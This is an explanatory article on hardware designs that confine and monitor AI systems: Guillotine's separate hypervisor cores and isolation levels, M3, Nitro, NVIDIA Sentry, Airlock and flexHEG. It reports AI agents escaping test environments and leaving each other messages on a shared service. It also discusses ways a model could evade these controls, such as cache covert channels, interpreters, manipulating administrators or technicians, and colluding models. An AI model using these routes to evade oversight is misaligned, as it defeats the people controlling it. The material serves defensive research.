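# Forcing AI computations through a separate monitored hardware unit

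## What it means for hardware to force a computation through a monitored unit

A monitored hardware unit is a computer component that performs certain computations for the rest of the machine, checking each request first. Engineers have built such units for decades, mostly to guard encryption keys. The newer idea is to use one as a safeguard on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI system would run on ordinary chips but would have to send some of its work through the monitored unit, with no way to bypass it.

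The hard part is making the monitored unit unavoidable, which depends mostly on the rest of the machine. Many servers already contain a chip that can encrypt or sign data, but programs can still do similar work on the main processor. To force a computation through the unit, a designer must prevent the machine from doing it anywhere else, or make the result worthless unless it comes from the unit.

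The *host system* is the general-purpose processors, accelerators and memory on which the AI runs. The problem only makes sense if the whole host is treated as untrusted, because the AI, or someone who has taken it over, may control any software there. The *monitored unit* is the separate hardware. The *monitor* is the logic that inspects each request and allows, changes or refuses it. It may be inside the unit or beside it.

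Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the question more concrete. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), network isolation failed at a shared internal service for installing software, which the agents were allowed to use and which had its own internet connection. In the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, so the Claude models had no network isolation to break. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped consists of checking access paths, watching logs live and reading transcripts more closely. It does not mention new hardware.

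### The parts of an AI server

A server for AI work usually has one or two general-purpose processors, which run the operating system, and several *accelerators*, chips such as GPUs that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. The processors have main memory beside them, and each accelerator has its own faster memory. Buses connect these components to one another, to the disks and to the network card. A bus is a set of wires with rules about which part may send and when. In larger machines, the accelerators are also linked directly to one another. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine or replace its low-level software.

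When a user's question arrives over the network, the network card writes it into main memory. A program on the main processor prepares it and passes its address to the accelerator, which fetches the data, performs many billions of multiplications and writes the answer back to main memory, where the network card reads it. The main processor starts and coordinates these steps, but the devices move nearly all the data themselves by *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets them read or write memory without the processor handling each transfer.

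DMA can bypass the check that keeps ordinary programs apart. When a program on the main processor reads or writes memory, memory-management hardware checks the address and blocks any access outside the region the program may use. Rushby (1981) noted in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that on most machines of the time, DMA used absolute addresses and so bypassed this hardware. A program that could not access a piece of memory directly might still be able to read or write it through a disk controller.

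Later machines added the *IOMMU*, hardware that limits which memory addresses a device may reach by DMA. On an ordinary server, the operating system fills in the IOMMU's table of permissions. This works when the operating system is trustworthy but the devices may not be. If the host is untrusted, something outside it has to control the table.

An *interrupt* is a signal that makes a processor leave its current work and run a designated routine, as when a network card signals that data has arrived. A *stall* pauses a processor or a transfer until some condition is met, such as an approval. If a machine only interrupts the monitor when a transfer takes place, the data may have moved before the monitor checks it. Stalling the transfer keeps the data in place until the monitor responds, but it also delays everything that depends on the data.

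### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such a check comes from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained that the existing defences were inadequate because they were designed to keep outsiders out, whereas the new threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any kind of program. An AI that can write and run code on its own server is in much the same position as that user.

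Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*: a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, to data or to a device against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column for an object, such as a file or a printer, and each entry gives the permitted actions, such as read, write or execute. The hardware and software that apply the table must meet three requirements:

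- nobody can tamper with them;
- the machine always invokes them;
- they are small enough for analysis and tests that are demonstrably complete.

Anderson included the third requirement because without complete analysis nobody can know whether the other two hold, and there is then no basis for calling the system secure.

He applied the test to a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined a user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and testers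 had broken into it repeatedly.

Anderson also distinguished between database queries and general programming, a distinction that bears directly on AI. He thought that even the machines of 1972 could answer database queries securely, provided that users could only submit queries and that the people who built and maintained the system were reliable. General programming made the problem hard. A monitor can check every request on a short list, but a user who can write programs can combine permitted operations in ways that the designer never listed.

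His concept left out user identification, the physical protection of the machine and the protection of its communications, and it assumed that the hardware works properly. This was reasonable for a guarded Air Force computer room, but it is less reasonable if the owner of the AI server is among the people the monitor is supposed to constrain.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second of Anderson's requirements the name most engineers now use, *complete mediation*, which means that the system checks every access to every object. They wrote that the rule must hold during startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance, as well as in normal running. They also called for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and warned designers to be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because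 the permission may have changed since. On a modern server, the rule also covers the management controller and the routines that run before the operating system loads.

Their simplest example is a hardware check on the wires between processor and memory. A special register holds a base and a bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound 10,000, the program may use the 10,000 locations that start at address 40,000, and the hardware compares every memory reference with those limits. A program that could change the register could evade the check, so Saltzer and Schroeder added a bit that marks whether the processor is running the supervisor, the program in charge of all the others, and let only the supervisor load the register. The bit needed protection too, so a user's program could switch it on only by handing control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point in the same step. This small scheme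 has three layers, and a fault in the supervisor defeats all of them. The IOMMU raises the same issue for devices instead of programs.

Another of their principles, *least common mechanism*, was to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on, since each is a potential path for information between them. The software-installation service in OpenAI's incident closely fits this description. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation used it to leave messages for one another as well as to reach the internet.

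Saltzer and Schroeder explained why this is hard to prove. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a design meets it means showing that the designer anticipated every possible threat. Nobody at the time knew how to do that for a large general-purpose system. They offered their principles as warnings about where trouble was likely.

### Making one machine behave like several

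One response to that difficulty is to shrink the part of the machine that needs the proof. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure would defeat the protection. Rushby used the term for both a security kernel, which is the small core of an operating system that enforces the rules, and the programs allowed to break those rules.

Such programs turned out to be hard to avoid. Military kernels enforced one rule across the machine, that information could not flow from a higher grade of secrecy to a lower one. The program that queued documents for the printer had to run at the highest grade to read everyone's files. It could not delete a low-grade file after printing it, because the deletion would have counted as a high-grade program acting on low-grade data. Designers exempted this program from the rule, and then exempted the backup software and parts of the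 network software. Each exempt program joined the trusted computing base, and no existing theory covered the combination of the kernel and these programs.

Rushby proposed starting from a design in which each function has its own computer in its own box, with a few known cables between the boxes. Much of the security then comes from the absence of other cables, and only the boxes that do something critical need close analysis. A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. Its only task is to give each component an environment that the component cannot distinguish from a box of its own, with only the permitted channels.

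Rushby's main example closely resembles a monitored unit. A device sits between a computer and a network and must encrypt everything that the computer's users send. It has a "red" side, which handles readable data, a "black" side, which faces the network, and an encryption unit between them. The two sides also have to exchange some unencrypted information, such as packet headers, so a second channel bypasses the encryption. The software on the red side is too large to verify and might send users' data through the bypass. Rushby's design therefore puts a small "censor" on the bypass, which passes only traffic that has the form of legitimate headers. He did not claim that this stops every leak, but he judged that a fairly simple censor could cut the capacity for illicit communication to an acceptable level.

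In a design like this, which channels connect red and black matters more than whether the two can communicate. Rushby suggested an indirect way to show that only the permitted channels exist. One replaces each permitted channel with two disconnected ends, as if cutting a cable, and then proves that the components are completely isolated. If they are, there were no other channels between them.

The isolation itself has an exact definition. Let $X$ be the state of the real machine, and let $R(X)$ and $B(X)$ be the parts of that state that the red and black components can see. When the machine performs an operation $f$ for red, two things must hold:

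$$R(f(X)) = f_R(R(X)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad B(f(X)) = B(X).$$

Here $f_R$ is the operation that red would have performed on a private machine. The left-hand condition means that red gets the same result it would have got alone, and the right-hand condition means that black's view does not change. Four more conditions cover input and output devices. One requires that a device belonging to another component not alter red's view, which uncontrolled DMA would let it do.

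Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built a working kernel of this type for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. It was small partly because the designers permanently excluded DMA from the system and made up the lost speed with special-purpose hardware. The kernel also did no scheduling, so each component ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. Neither choice transfers easily to an AI server, because accelerators depend on DMA for their data and an untrusted AI might not give up the processor.

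Kernels are also limited in what they can guarantee. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a system built around a kernel can rigorously guarantee that it will not do certain things it should not do (faults of commission). "The AI must use the unit" requires the AI to do something, so before hardware can enforce it, someone has to restate it as a prohibition, namely that the AI cannot get or use the result without the unit. Whether the requirement can be restated this way depends on what the unit is supposed to control.

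### Functions, resources and effects

A unit might mediate a *function*, meaning any calculation of a given kind, wherever and however the machine performs it. It might also mediate a *resource*, such as memory, network bandwidth or processor time, or an *effect*, meaning a change outside the host, such as a message, a signature or the movement of a robot arm.

A reference monitor works well for resources and effects because a stretch of memory has addresses and a network connection has a plug, so a designer can put a check in front of them and look for other routes. It works badly for functions. In Anderson's table, a column can stand for a particular stored program, and an entry can deny a user the right to execute it, but no column stands for everything that would compute the same answer. A user who may write programs can write another that computes the same answer, and it would appear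 in the table as a new object belonging to that user.

The categories overlap. If a calculation needs $N$ operations and is useful only within a time $T$, a host that can perform fewer than $N/T$ operations per second outside the unit cannot finish it in time, so controlling a resource amounts to controlling a function. But a host that can run a large AI model can do a great deal of arithmetic, so this helps only with calculations that are very heavy by comparison, or on machines where the unit also controls most of the accelerators' time.

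Suppose an engineering company runs an AI on a server that contains a monitored unit. The company has a rule that the AI must use the unit to sign payment orders and to simulate fluid flow.

For payments, the unit stores a secret key $k$ and the company's bank holds the matching public key $p$. The AI drafts an order $m$ with a payee, an amount and a serial number, and the host sends it to the unit. The monitor checks the order against the company's rules, such as a list of known suppliers and a daily limit. If the order passes, the unit computes a signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(k, m)$ and returns it. The bank pays only if $\mathrm{Verify}(p, m, s)$ succeeds and the serial number is new. Even if the AI knows the signing algorithm and has ample computing power, it has no practical way to produce a valid $s$ without $k$. The payment has to go through the unit because the host lacks the key and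 the bank refuses unsigned orders. The scheme can still fail if the key leaks, if the bank accepts instructions by some other route, or if the AI gets the monitor to approve an order it should have refused.

The simulation works quite differently. A program divides the fluid into cells and works out the contents of each cell at the next moment from the cell itself and its neighbours. In the simplest case, a dye carried along a pipe at a steady speed $c$, the rule for cell $i$ is

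$$u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i - \frac{c\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}\,(u_i - u_{i-1}),$$

where $u_i$ is the concentration of dye in the cell, $\Delta x$ the length of a cell and $\Delta t$ the time step. Realistic flows need longer formulas and millions of cells, but still only arithmetic. The host already has every number on the right-hand side, along with processors that can subtract and multiply. The unit may be faster, but it holds no secret ingredient. Nor does a single multiplication carry any mark that it belongs to a fluid simulation, when the AI model itself consists largely of multiplications and additions.

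The company could tell its engineers to accept only simulation results that bear the unit's signature. This rule would be useful, and hardware could support it, because it restricts an effect of the computation. The AI could not pass off its own results as approved ones, but it could still run the simulation privately and act on what it found.

Proposals differ mainly in which parts of the machine they put beyond the AI's reach. Some designers would give the monitor its own processor cores and memory, and make these the AI's only way out of the machine. Others would place a checking processor on the data path into and out of each accelerator, so that everything entering or leaving the chip that does most of the computation is checked. A cheaper proposal uses the trusted execution environments in today's chips, which are protected areas whose code and data other software on the machine cannot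 read or change. It combines them with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded. Sceptics accept that hardware can guard a key or a cable, but argue that a general-purpose computer can carry out the same calculation somewhere else, if necessary by emulating the missing hardware in software.

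## The case for giving the monitor its own cores and the AI no other way out

A cloud server often runs several customers' operating systems, called guests. A program called the *hypervisor* divides the machine among them and controls what each can reach. It normally runs on the same processor cores as the guests, and both leave traces in the cores' caches and other internal stores. A guest can therefore learn about the hypervisor by timing its own work. If a memory access takes longer than usual, the hypervisor may have pushed that data out of the cache. Engineers call this kind of unintended leak a *side channel*.

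Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, argued that the monitor for a dangerous AI should not share a core with it. They had in mind a deployed model that studies its own confinement to escape, or that tries to improve itself without limit. Their design gives the monitor, a hypervisor, its own cores and memory, and makes it the only route from the model to the network, the disks and the GPUs. Much of the protection comes from leaving out wires, as in Rushby's separate boxes.

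### Model cores and hypervisor cores

Once the machine has started, Guillotine's *model cores* run only the model's code and its *hypervisor cores* run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own caches and main memory. No bus runs from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the model has no instruction that could read or change it. The hypervisor cores, however, have private buses to the model cores and to the model's memory. Through these a hypervisor core can:

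- pause everything on a model core;
- read and change the registers of a paused core and the contents of its memory;
- set watchpoints, which raise a signal when the model reaches a chosen instruction or touches a chosen memory location;
- lock the model's executable memory;
- clear the core's hidden internal state;
- run the core one instruction at a time, or let it resume;
- cut its power.

The lock on executable memory is meant to stop the model from adding to its own code. Memory-management hardware marks each page of memory as holding data or instructions. With the lock on, a model core cannot create new pages of instructions or write to existing ones. Mickens and colleagues think this would need little hardware, because it only has to store a base and a bound for the permitted region, much as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. They compare the lock to a protection that Apple already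 uses for its operating-system kernels.

The lock fixes the machine code on the model cores but does not limit what that code can calculate. An interpreter, such as the one that runs Python, reads each program as data and carries out its steps with instructions already in memory, so an AI agent with an interpreter could still write and run new programs.

Clearing hidden state is meant to stop a model from recovering data that the hypervisor has deleted. If the hypervisor pauses a model, searches its memory and deletes something suspicious, the model might already have encoded a copy in the state of a cache, which it could recover by timing its own memory accesses when it resumes. This would be a covert channel in which the model is both sender and receiver.

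All these powers apply to model cores and their main memory, but a large model's weights and intermediate values are mostly in GPU memory. Guillotine treats a GPU as a device, so a hypervisor core would have to operate the GPU to reach them. Mickens and colleagues write that their design lets hypervisor cores examine and alter each step of the model's calculation, but they do not explain how this would work while a GPU is performing the step.

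### How a request reaches a device

The model communicates with devices through *ports*. A port is a permission, granted by the hypervisor, to use one particular device, and it corresponds to an address in a region of memory that both groups of cores can reach. Take the engineering company whose AI sends payment orders to a bank. Under Guillotine, an order would travel as follows:

1. The model writes the order into the shared region, then writes to the address of its network port.
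2. The second write raises an interrupt on a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core reads the order and examines it.
4. If the order passes, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself and sends the order.
5. When the bank replies, the hypervisor core copies the reply into the shared region.
6. It then raises an interrupt on the model core, which collects the reply.

The interrupt cannot come too late here, because nothing reaches the device until a hypervisor core starts the transfer. The model core can do other work in the meantime, unless it needs the reply to continue. The shared region is the only memory that both sides can write to, so the hypervisor has to handle it carefully.

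A model could also try to overwhelm a hypervisor core with requests. To counter this, Guillotine's interrupt hardware limits how fast requests can arrive. Mickens and colleagues point to a similar filter in the iPhone's security processor.

Step 4 is slower than the usual practice in data centres. Many network cards can appear as several smaller cards, and the hypervisor can assign one to each guest (SR-IOV). The guest then sends and receives data without the hypervisor's involvement. Mickens and colleagues forbid this because the hypervisor must observe every exchange between model and device as it happens. The rule also prevents the model from controlling direct memory access, because the hypervisor core chooses the addresses.

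Every input and output passes through the hypervisor cores, so they can log all of it. They can also pause the model and save its intermediate state, so an auditor can examine that state as well as the logs.

### Why the model cores need no trapping

A conventional guest operating system is written to control a whole machine, so it issues instructions that would affect other guests, such as those that change the map of physical memory. When it does, the processor *traps*, meaning it stops the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which imitates the instruction's effect for that guest. Popek and Goldberg worked out in 1974 which processors can support this method.

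Guillotine's model cores have no sensitive instructions of this kind. They cannot physically reach the hypervisor's memory, no instruction in their set acts on a hypervisor core, and devices respond only to hypervisor cores. The model can therefore use every instruction its core offers. It can run its own operating system and handle its own timer interrupts and division errors without the hypervisor's help.

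This makes the hypervisor much simpler. It does not need the extra layer of memory tables that usually keeps guests apart, or a scheduler to share out cores, because the model keeps the cores it receives. In its reply, *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, the hypervisor company Edera called this simplification the paper's most valuable idea, though it was sceptical of the rest.

A simpler hypervisor is also easier to prove correct. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof for theirs, like the one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. If the hypervisor nevertheless fails one of its internal checks, it shuts the system down.

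The part of this design that controls access to devices is strong by Anderson's three requirements. The model cannot tamper with the hypervisor because it has no wires to the hypervisor's cores. It cannot skip the check because only a hypervisor core can operate a device, and the hypervisor may be small enough to verify. All of this depends on the machine having only the wires in the drawing, so the design calls for tamper-evident hardware and periodic inspections. Mickens and colleagues want inspectors to look for added as well as altered parts, because a persuasive model might talk a technician into installing something. A separate control console also uses attestation to check that the machine is genuine and running the right hypervisor before anyone loads a model.

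### Isolation levels, votes and the heartbeat

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The hypervisor can impose the first three in software, while the others need switches, cutters or worse.

| Level | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks |
| 2 | Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| 3 | Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination |
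| 4 | Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| 5 | Decapitation | The machinery damages the cables, so people must replace them by hand |
| 6 | Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

The software hypervisor can only move the system to a stricter isolation level. Only the control console, which has seven human administrators and its own buses to the hypervisor cores, can relax the isolation. Five administrators must agree to relax it, but three are enough to tighten it.

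Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators. If it won over four of them, they could not free it, and the other three could still shut it down. If it won over five, they could free it, and the other two could not shut it down.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange a regular signal, or *heartbeat*. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. An attacker who cut the connection to the console would therefore stop the model instead of releasing it, but a loose cable could also stop it. Mickens and colleagues do not give the interval between signals or estimate how often false alarms would occur.

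Edera considered the most drastic levels closer to science fiction than to engineering. The rest of the design does not depend on them, because a model that has lost its power and cables at level 4 is already inactive. The last two levels matter mainly if someone might reconnect it.

None of this protects against a model that runs on some other machine. Mickens and colleagues therefore propose regulations that would require the most dangerous models to run on Guillotine hardware, with inspectors checking the installations in person. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw their basic idea as a response to the fact that proposed AI safety policies often lack robust technical means of enforcement.

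### Machines that engineers have built

The Guillotine paper reports no prototype and no measurements, and nobody seems to have built the design since. It would need new processors. Mickens and colleagues wrote that its isolation needs a different kind of hardware support from today's virtualisation features. *Governed MCP* (2026), a later paper on controlling AI agents' tools, instead describes Guillotine as a system for commodity processors, with custom silicon as a later step. Evidence on whether such a machine is practical has to come from related systems.

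One of these is M3, a chip architecture and operating system that researchers at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden are developing. An M3 chip consists of tiles joined by a small on-chip network. A tile may hold a processor core, an accelerator or a connection to memory. The motive is close to Guillotine's. *M³*, the abstract of a FOSDEM talk, says attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre showed that complex general-purpose cores should no longer be trusted to enforce isolation. M3 gives that job to a simple circuit between each tile and the network, called the *trusted communication unit*. *A Trusted Communication Unit for Secure Tiled Hardware Architectures*, by Haas and Asmussen, explains that no tile can communicate with another by default.

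A small operating-system kernel on its own tile decides which channels to open. It writes each permission into the units at both ends and can later withdraw it. *Towards Disaggregation-Native Data Streaming between Devices* (2024) describes a split between setting up a channel and using it. Once the kernel has opened a channel, the tiles exchange data directly and their units enforce the limits without calling the kernel again, which keeps it from becoming a bottleneck.

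*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma, 2025) applies the idea to AI accelerators from outside suppliers, whose inner workings the buyer usually cannot see. The design places the accelerator in a tile with a small controlling core, some memory and a communication unit. The accelerator can reach only designated parts of that memory, and anything that leaves the tile has to pass through the communication unit.

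One example is a voice assistant at home. One accelerator turns speech into text, another works out what the speaker wants, and a calendar program carries out the request. The speech accelerator can reach the microphone data but not the calendar, so a hidden fault in it could do little harm elsewhere.

The full design has 11 tiles and covers 10.28 square millimetres in a 22-nanometre process, with memory taking up 54 per cent of that area. The communication units together take up about 6 per cent of the chip. A unit occupies 7.7 per cent of the AI accelerator's tile, between 6.2 and 9.8 per cent of each processor tile, and 33.4 per cent of the input/output tile, which measures only 0.27 square millimetres.

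These figures come from a finished layout, not from measurements on a manufactured chip. Pauls and colleagues do not report power use or the delay the communication units add. Earlier M3 hardware exists, and lecture slides from the Barkhausen Institut show a chip of 3.94 by 3.64 millimetres made in the same kind of process.

M3 is good evidence that a designer can put a hardware gate in front of every component with a modest increase in chip area. It is weaker evidence about AI servers, because the accelerator in the 2025 design performs 32 billion operations a second and a data-centre GPU performs tens of thousands of times as many. The gates also control only which tiles may communicate and which memory they may reach. They do not check whether a message is harmful. For M3 to work like Guillotine, its kernel would have to give the AI's tiles a single channel, leading to a monitor on another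 tile, and give only that monitor channels to the outside.

The idea of a separate core for the policy is older than either project. *Network-on-Chip Firewall* (2014) describes a prototype that used filters on the on-chip network to keep two copies of Linux apart. A dedicated "integrity core" held the filter rules, and the researchers formally analysed parts of the filter circuit.

Amazon has used a related arrangement on a far larger scale. Since 2017, it has moved the network, storage and management work of its cloud servers onto separate Nitro cards, which have their own processors and memory. A Nitro card looks like an ordinary disk or network adapter to the customer's operating system, but it also applies the rules about which machines may communicate, encrypts data and exchanges it with the rest of Amazon's network. Another chip on the main board stops the server's own processors from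 rewriting its low-level software.

Amazon also rents out "bare-metal" servers, on which it runs no hypervisor. The customer's software controls every main processor, but its network traffic still has to pass through the cards. An untrusted AI host would be in a similar position. These servers also show that separate hardware can handle the input and output of busy commercial servers.

Nitro, however, has a different purpose from Guillotine. It protects Amazon and its other customers from whoever rents the machine, so it must check where traffic is going and whether the customer may send it there, but not what a message would do. The cards also do not sit between the processors and the GPUs, and the customer's software operates the GPUs directly.

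In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a version for AI agents, the Open Agent Safety Platform. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) said it did so because of recent escapes from test environments. The hardware part, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 card, a network card with its own processors. According to *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026), the agent's software runs on the server's main processors, and the card sits on the only path from there to the AI model. The card inspects traffic in both directions, applies access rules, and reads the server's memory to check on the agent's surroundings.

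Controlling the path to the model is a clever choice because an agent can do little without the model's answers. An agent is a program that repeatedly queries a model to decide what to do next. The host has neither the model's weights nor the accelerators to run it, so it cannot produce those answers itself. In this respect the model resembles the signing key in the payment example. But Sentry's gate confines the agent's software, whereas Guillotine is supposed to confine the model itself.

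Sentry is also new, and most information about it comes from its maker, including the claim that it can contain an agent within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) noted that Sentry is part of a reference design and needs supported hardware. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* pointed out that one company supplies both the chips that run the agents and the chip that watches them. The article also called it an open question whether the system can reliably recognise bad behaviour.

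The best measurements come from *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), a research prototype that doesn't use separate cores. It runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and the processor's trusted execution features isolate the two from each other and from the host. The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk, so all its network and file requests go to the supervisor's, which checks them against a policy, adds any passwords or keys that an approved request needs, and logs its actions. These protections are supposed to hold even if the agent takes over its entire operating system.

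The Airlock team tested speed on a small development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware. The median round trip for a signal between the two virtual machines was 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 for a conventional method. Network throughput was 51 to 70 per cent lower than when the agent and supervisor shared a virtual machine. The team expects this reduction to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

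Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two virtual machines run on shared hardware, so an agent could still signal to an accomplice on the host through caches or the timing of its requests. Guillotine's separate cores and memory are meant to remove much of this risk. Airlock's measurements cover network and file traffic, whereas in Guillotine the hypervisor cores would also stand between the model and its GPUs. Edera objected that this could create serious bottlenecks, and Mickens and colleagues give no figures for them.

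### Deciding which requests to allow

Step 3 of the payment example contains most of the difficulty. Mickens and colleagues write that the hypervisor core serves a request "if the request is reasonable", but they leave that judgement to a misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box. Their design supplies the detector with evidence and acts on its output. They mention several existing methods that could serve as this detector. Some filter suspicious prompts or clean up the model's answers. Others look inside the model and either steer its internal activity away from harmful output or stop a calculation that enters a dangerous region.

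This approach lets researchers improve the detector without redesigning the processor, and it gives every method they try good access to the model's inputs, outputs and internal state.

But the detector belongs to the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues describe it as part of the software hypervisor, which they want to verify formally. A detector able to judge a capable AI's requests would probably be large and might be a neural network, for which no comparable proof exists. The detector, which decides what to allow, therefore probably cannot meet Anderson's third requirement, although the part of Guillotine that guards the devices may.

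The two parts also fail differently. If the detector misses something, the model does harm through a port it was allowed to use, without escaping. Edera argued that many AI systems are now agents with permission to change software or manage clusters of servers, and that a model that can write a convincing email has no need to break out. Edera also objected that detection has to suit the particular model, which weakens the claim to a general containment system. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best methods are specific to the model.

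Guillotine's rule for communication between AIs has a similar weakness. A Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself whenever it opens a network connection and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models cannot work together to improve one another. The agents in OpenAI's incident left messages for one another on a shared service. The hypervisor would have treated each of those messages as a connection to an ordinary server.

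The same rule could also interfere with normal work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which is more than the GPUs in many single servers can hold, so operators split such models across several machines. If each machine had a Guillotine hypervisor, the operators would need an exception, which the paper does not provide.

### Arithmetic on the model's own cores

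Guillotine checks the model's requests to devices but not the computations on the model's own cores, where the model can run any instruction without permission. A hypervisor core can pause the model and inspect its memory, or set a watchpoint, but both methods require knowing what to look for.

For the engineering company, Guillotine could enforce the rule about payments, because the signing unit would be a device behind a port and the model could not reach the unit or the bank by any other route. Guillotine could not enforce the rule about fluid simulation this way, because a small simulation would run on the model cores without producing any requests.

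A large simulation, by contrast, would need the GPUs. Guillotine treats a GPU like any other device, so the model would have to submit the job through a port, and a hypervisor core could refuse it or limit its running time. But the model's own calculations go to the same GPUs through the same kind of port, and they too are mostly multiplications and additions.

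## The case for a checking processor on the accelerator's data path

Guillotine's hypervisor can refuse to send a job to a GPU, but it can't monitor the job well once the GPU is running it. A proposal called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would instead seal each accelerator in a case with a small second processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would have to pass through that processor. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, developed the original concept. ARIA then commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025.

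The main adversary is also different. Mickens and colleagues wanted to contain a dangerous model, whereas flexHEG would mainly hold the owners of AI chips, including governments, to their promises. States that agreed to limit the training of very powerful models would each want proof that the others were complying, without revealing their own secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could take the place of an inspector whom all sides trust. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds the commercial argument that a country could export AI chips widely and still keep detailed guarantees about their use.

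Unlike a model, an owner can open the machine, so FlexHEG depends much more than Guillotine on the case around the chip.

### From the 2024 memo to the reports of 2025

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, first set out the proposal, with two central requirements. First, no technically viable method, even sophisticated physical tampering, can bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. Second, the people who set the rules must be able to change them without new hardware.

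Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the check, that the machine always invoke it, and that it be possible to analyze it completely. The no-bypass requirement combines the first two and applies them to an attacker with a laboratory. The flexibility requirement makes the third harder to meet, because a checker for rules that nobody has written yet has to run general programs, and engineers would need to verify its software again after every update.

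Dalrymple's original vision also had several states agree on rules that every chip would enforce automatically. The chips would report nothing to the authorities, who would not need to know who owned them. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe whether its user has malicious intentions. Nobody could justify trusting an untried mechanism to be flawless either, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of chip owners and locations.

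The 2025 reports therefore use the name more broadly. A flexHEG device could still enforce rules, but it could also just sign statements about what its accelerator had done, for example that training a model had used less than a certain amount of computation. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defined the concept as a set of requirements rather than a particular design. He divided the question of feasibility into six problems and said that not all of them had complete solutions.

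### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The *guarantee processor*, a small general-purpose computer, does the checking. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want its design to be open source so that rival states can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, circuits for encryption, and enough storage for months of logs. It accepts new software only if enough designated parties, say five of seven states, have signed it.

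The guarantee processor can be small because it does not have to repeat all the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to double-check one of the 192 blocks of arithmetic circuits in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. That is about half a per cent of the chip's computing power, so the processor could check only a small sample of the results.

A state might still suspect that a processor made by a rival has a hidden flaw. One option is to install three processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the output that at least two produce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also considers a pair of processors from two rival blocs, with all traffic passing through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. This would prevent either bloc from secretly letting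 its own work through, but either could stop the machine by making its processor produce a different output.

The *interlock* sits on the accelerator's data path and lets the guarantee processor check what passes through. In the full design, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the interlock. A job would arrive from the host and wait in a buffer. The guarantee processor would read some or all of it, compare it with the rules, and let it through or block it. Results would leave by the same route, and the interlock could encrypt them.

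Petrie and Aarne prefer to keep the guarantee processor out of the high-speed parts of this work. It would directly access a simple buffer and control the encryption circuits, while other hardware moved the data. But they acknowledge that an interlock has to get faster whenever the accelerator's connections do, while a passive sensor may not have to.

With an interlock, the guarantee processor receives the same data as the accelerator. A passive sensor, such as a power meter or a card in a spare slot that reads the accelerator's memory by DMA, would be much easier to add. But a sensor beside the data path cannot stop a job, and an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

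### Treating the accelerator as a black box

Chip designers keep the details of accelerators secret and release new models often. A checker that depended on those details would need the manufacturer's help and a redesign for each model. Petrie and Aarne argue that an interlock avoids much of this because it can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock has to interpret the traffic entering and leaving the accelerator, but it can work even if the circuits inside are untrusted.

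The pattern of traffic between accelerators can also show that they are training the same model, even though each one may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications when viewed alone.

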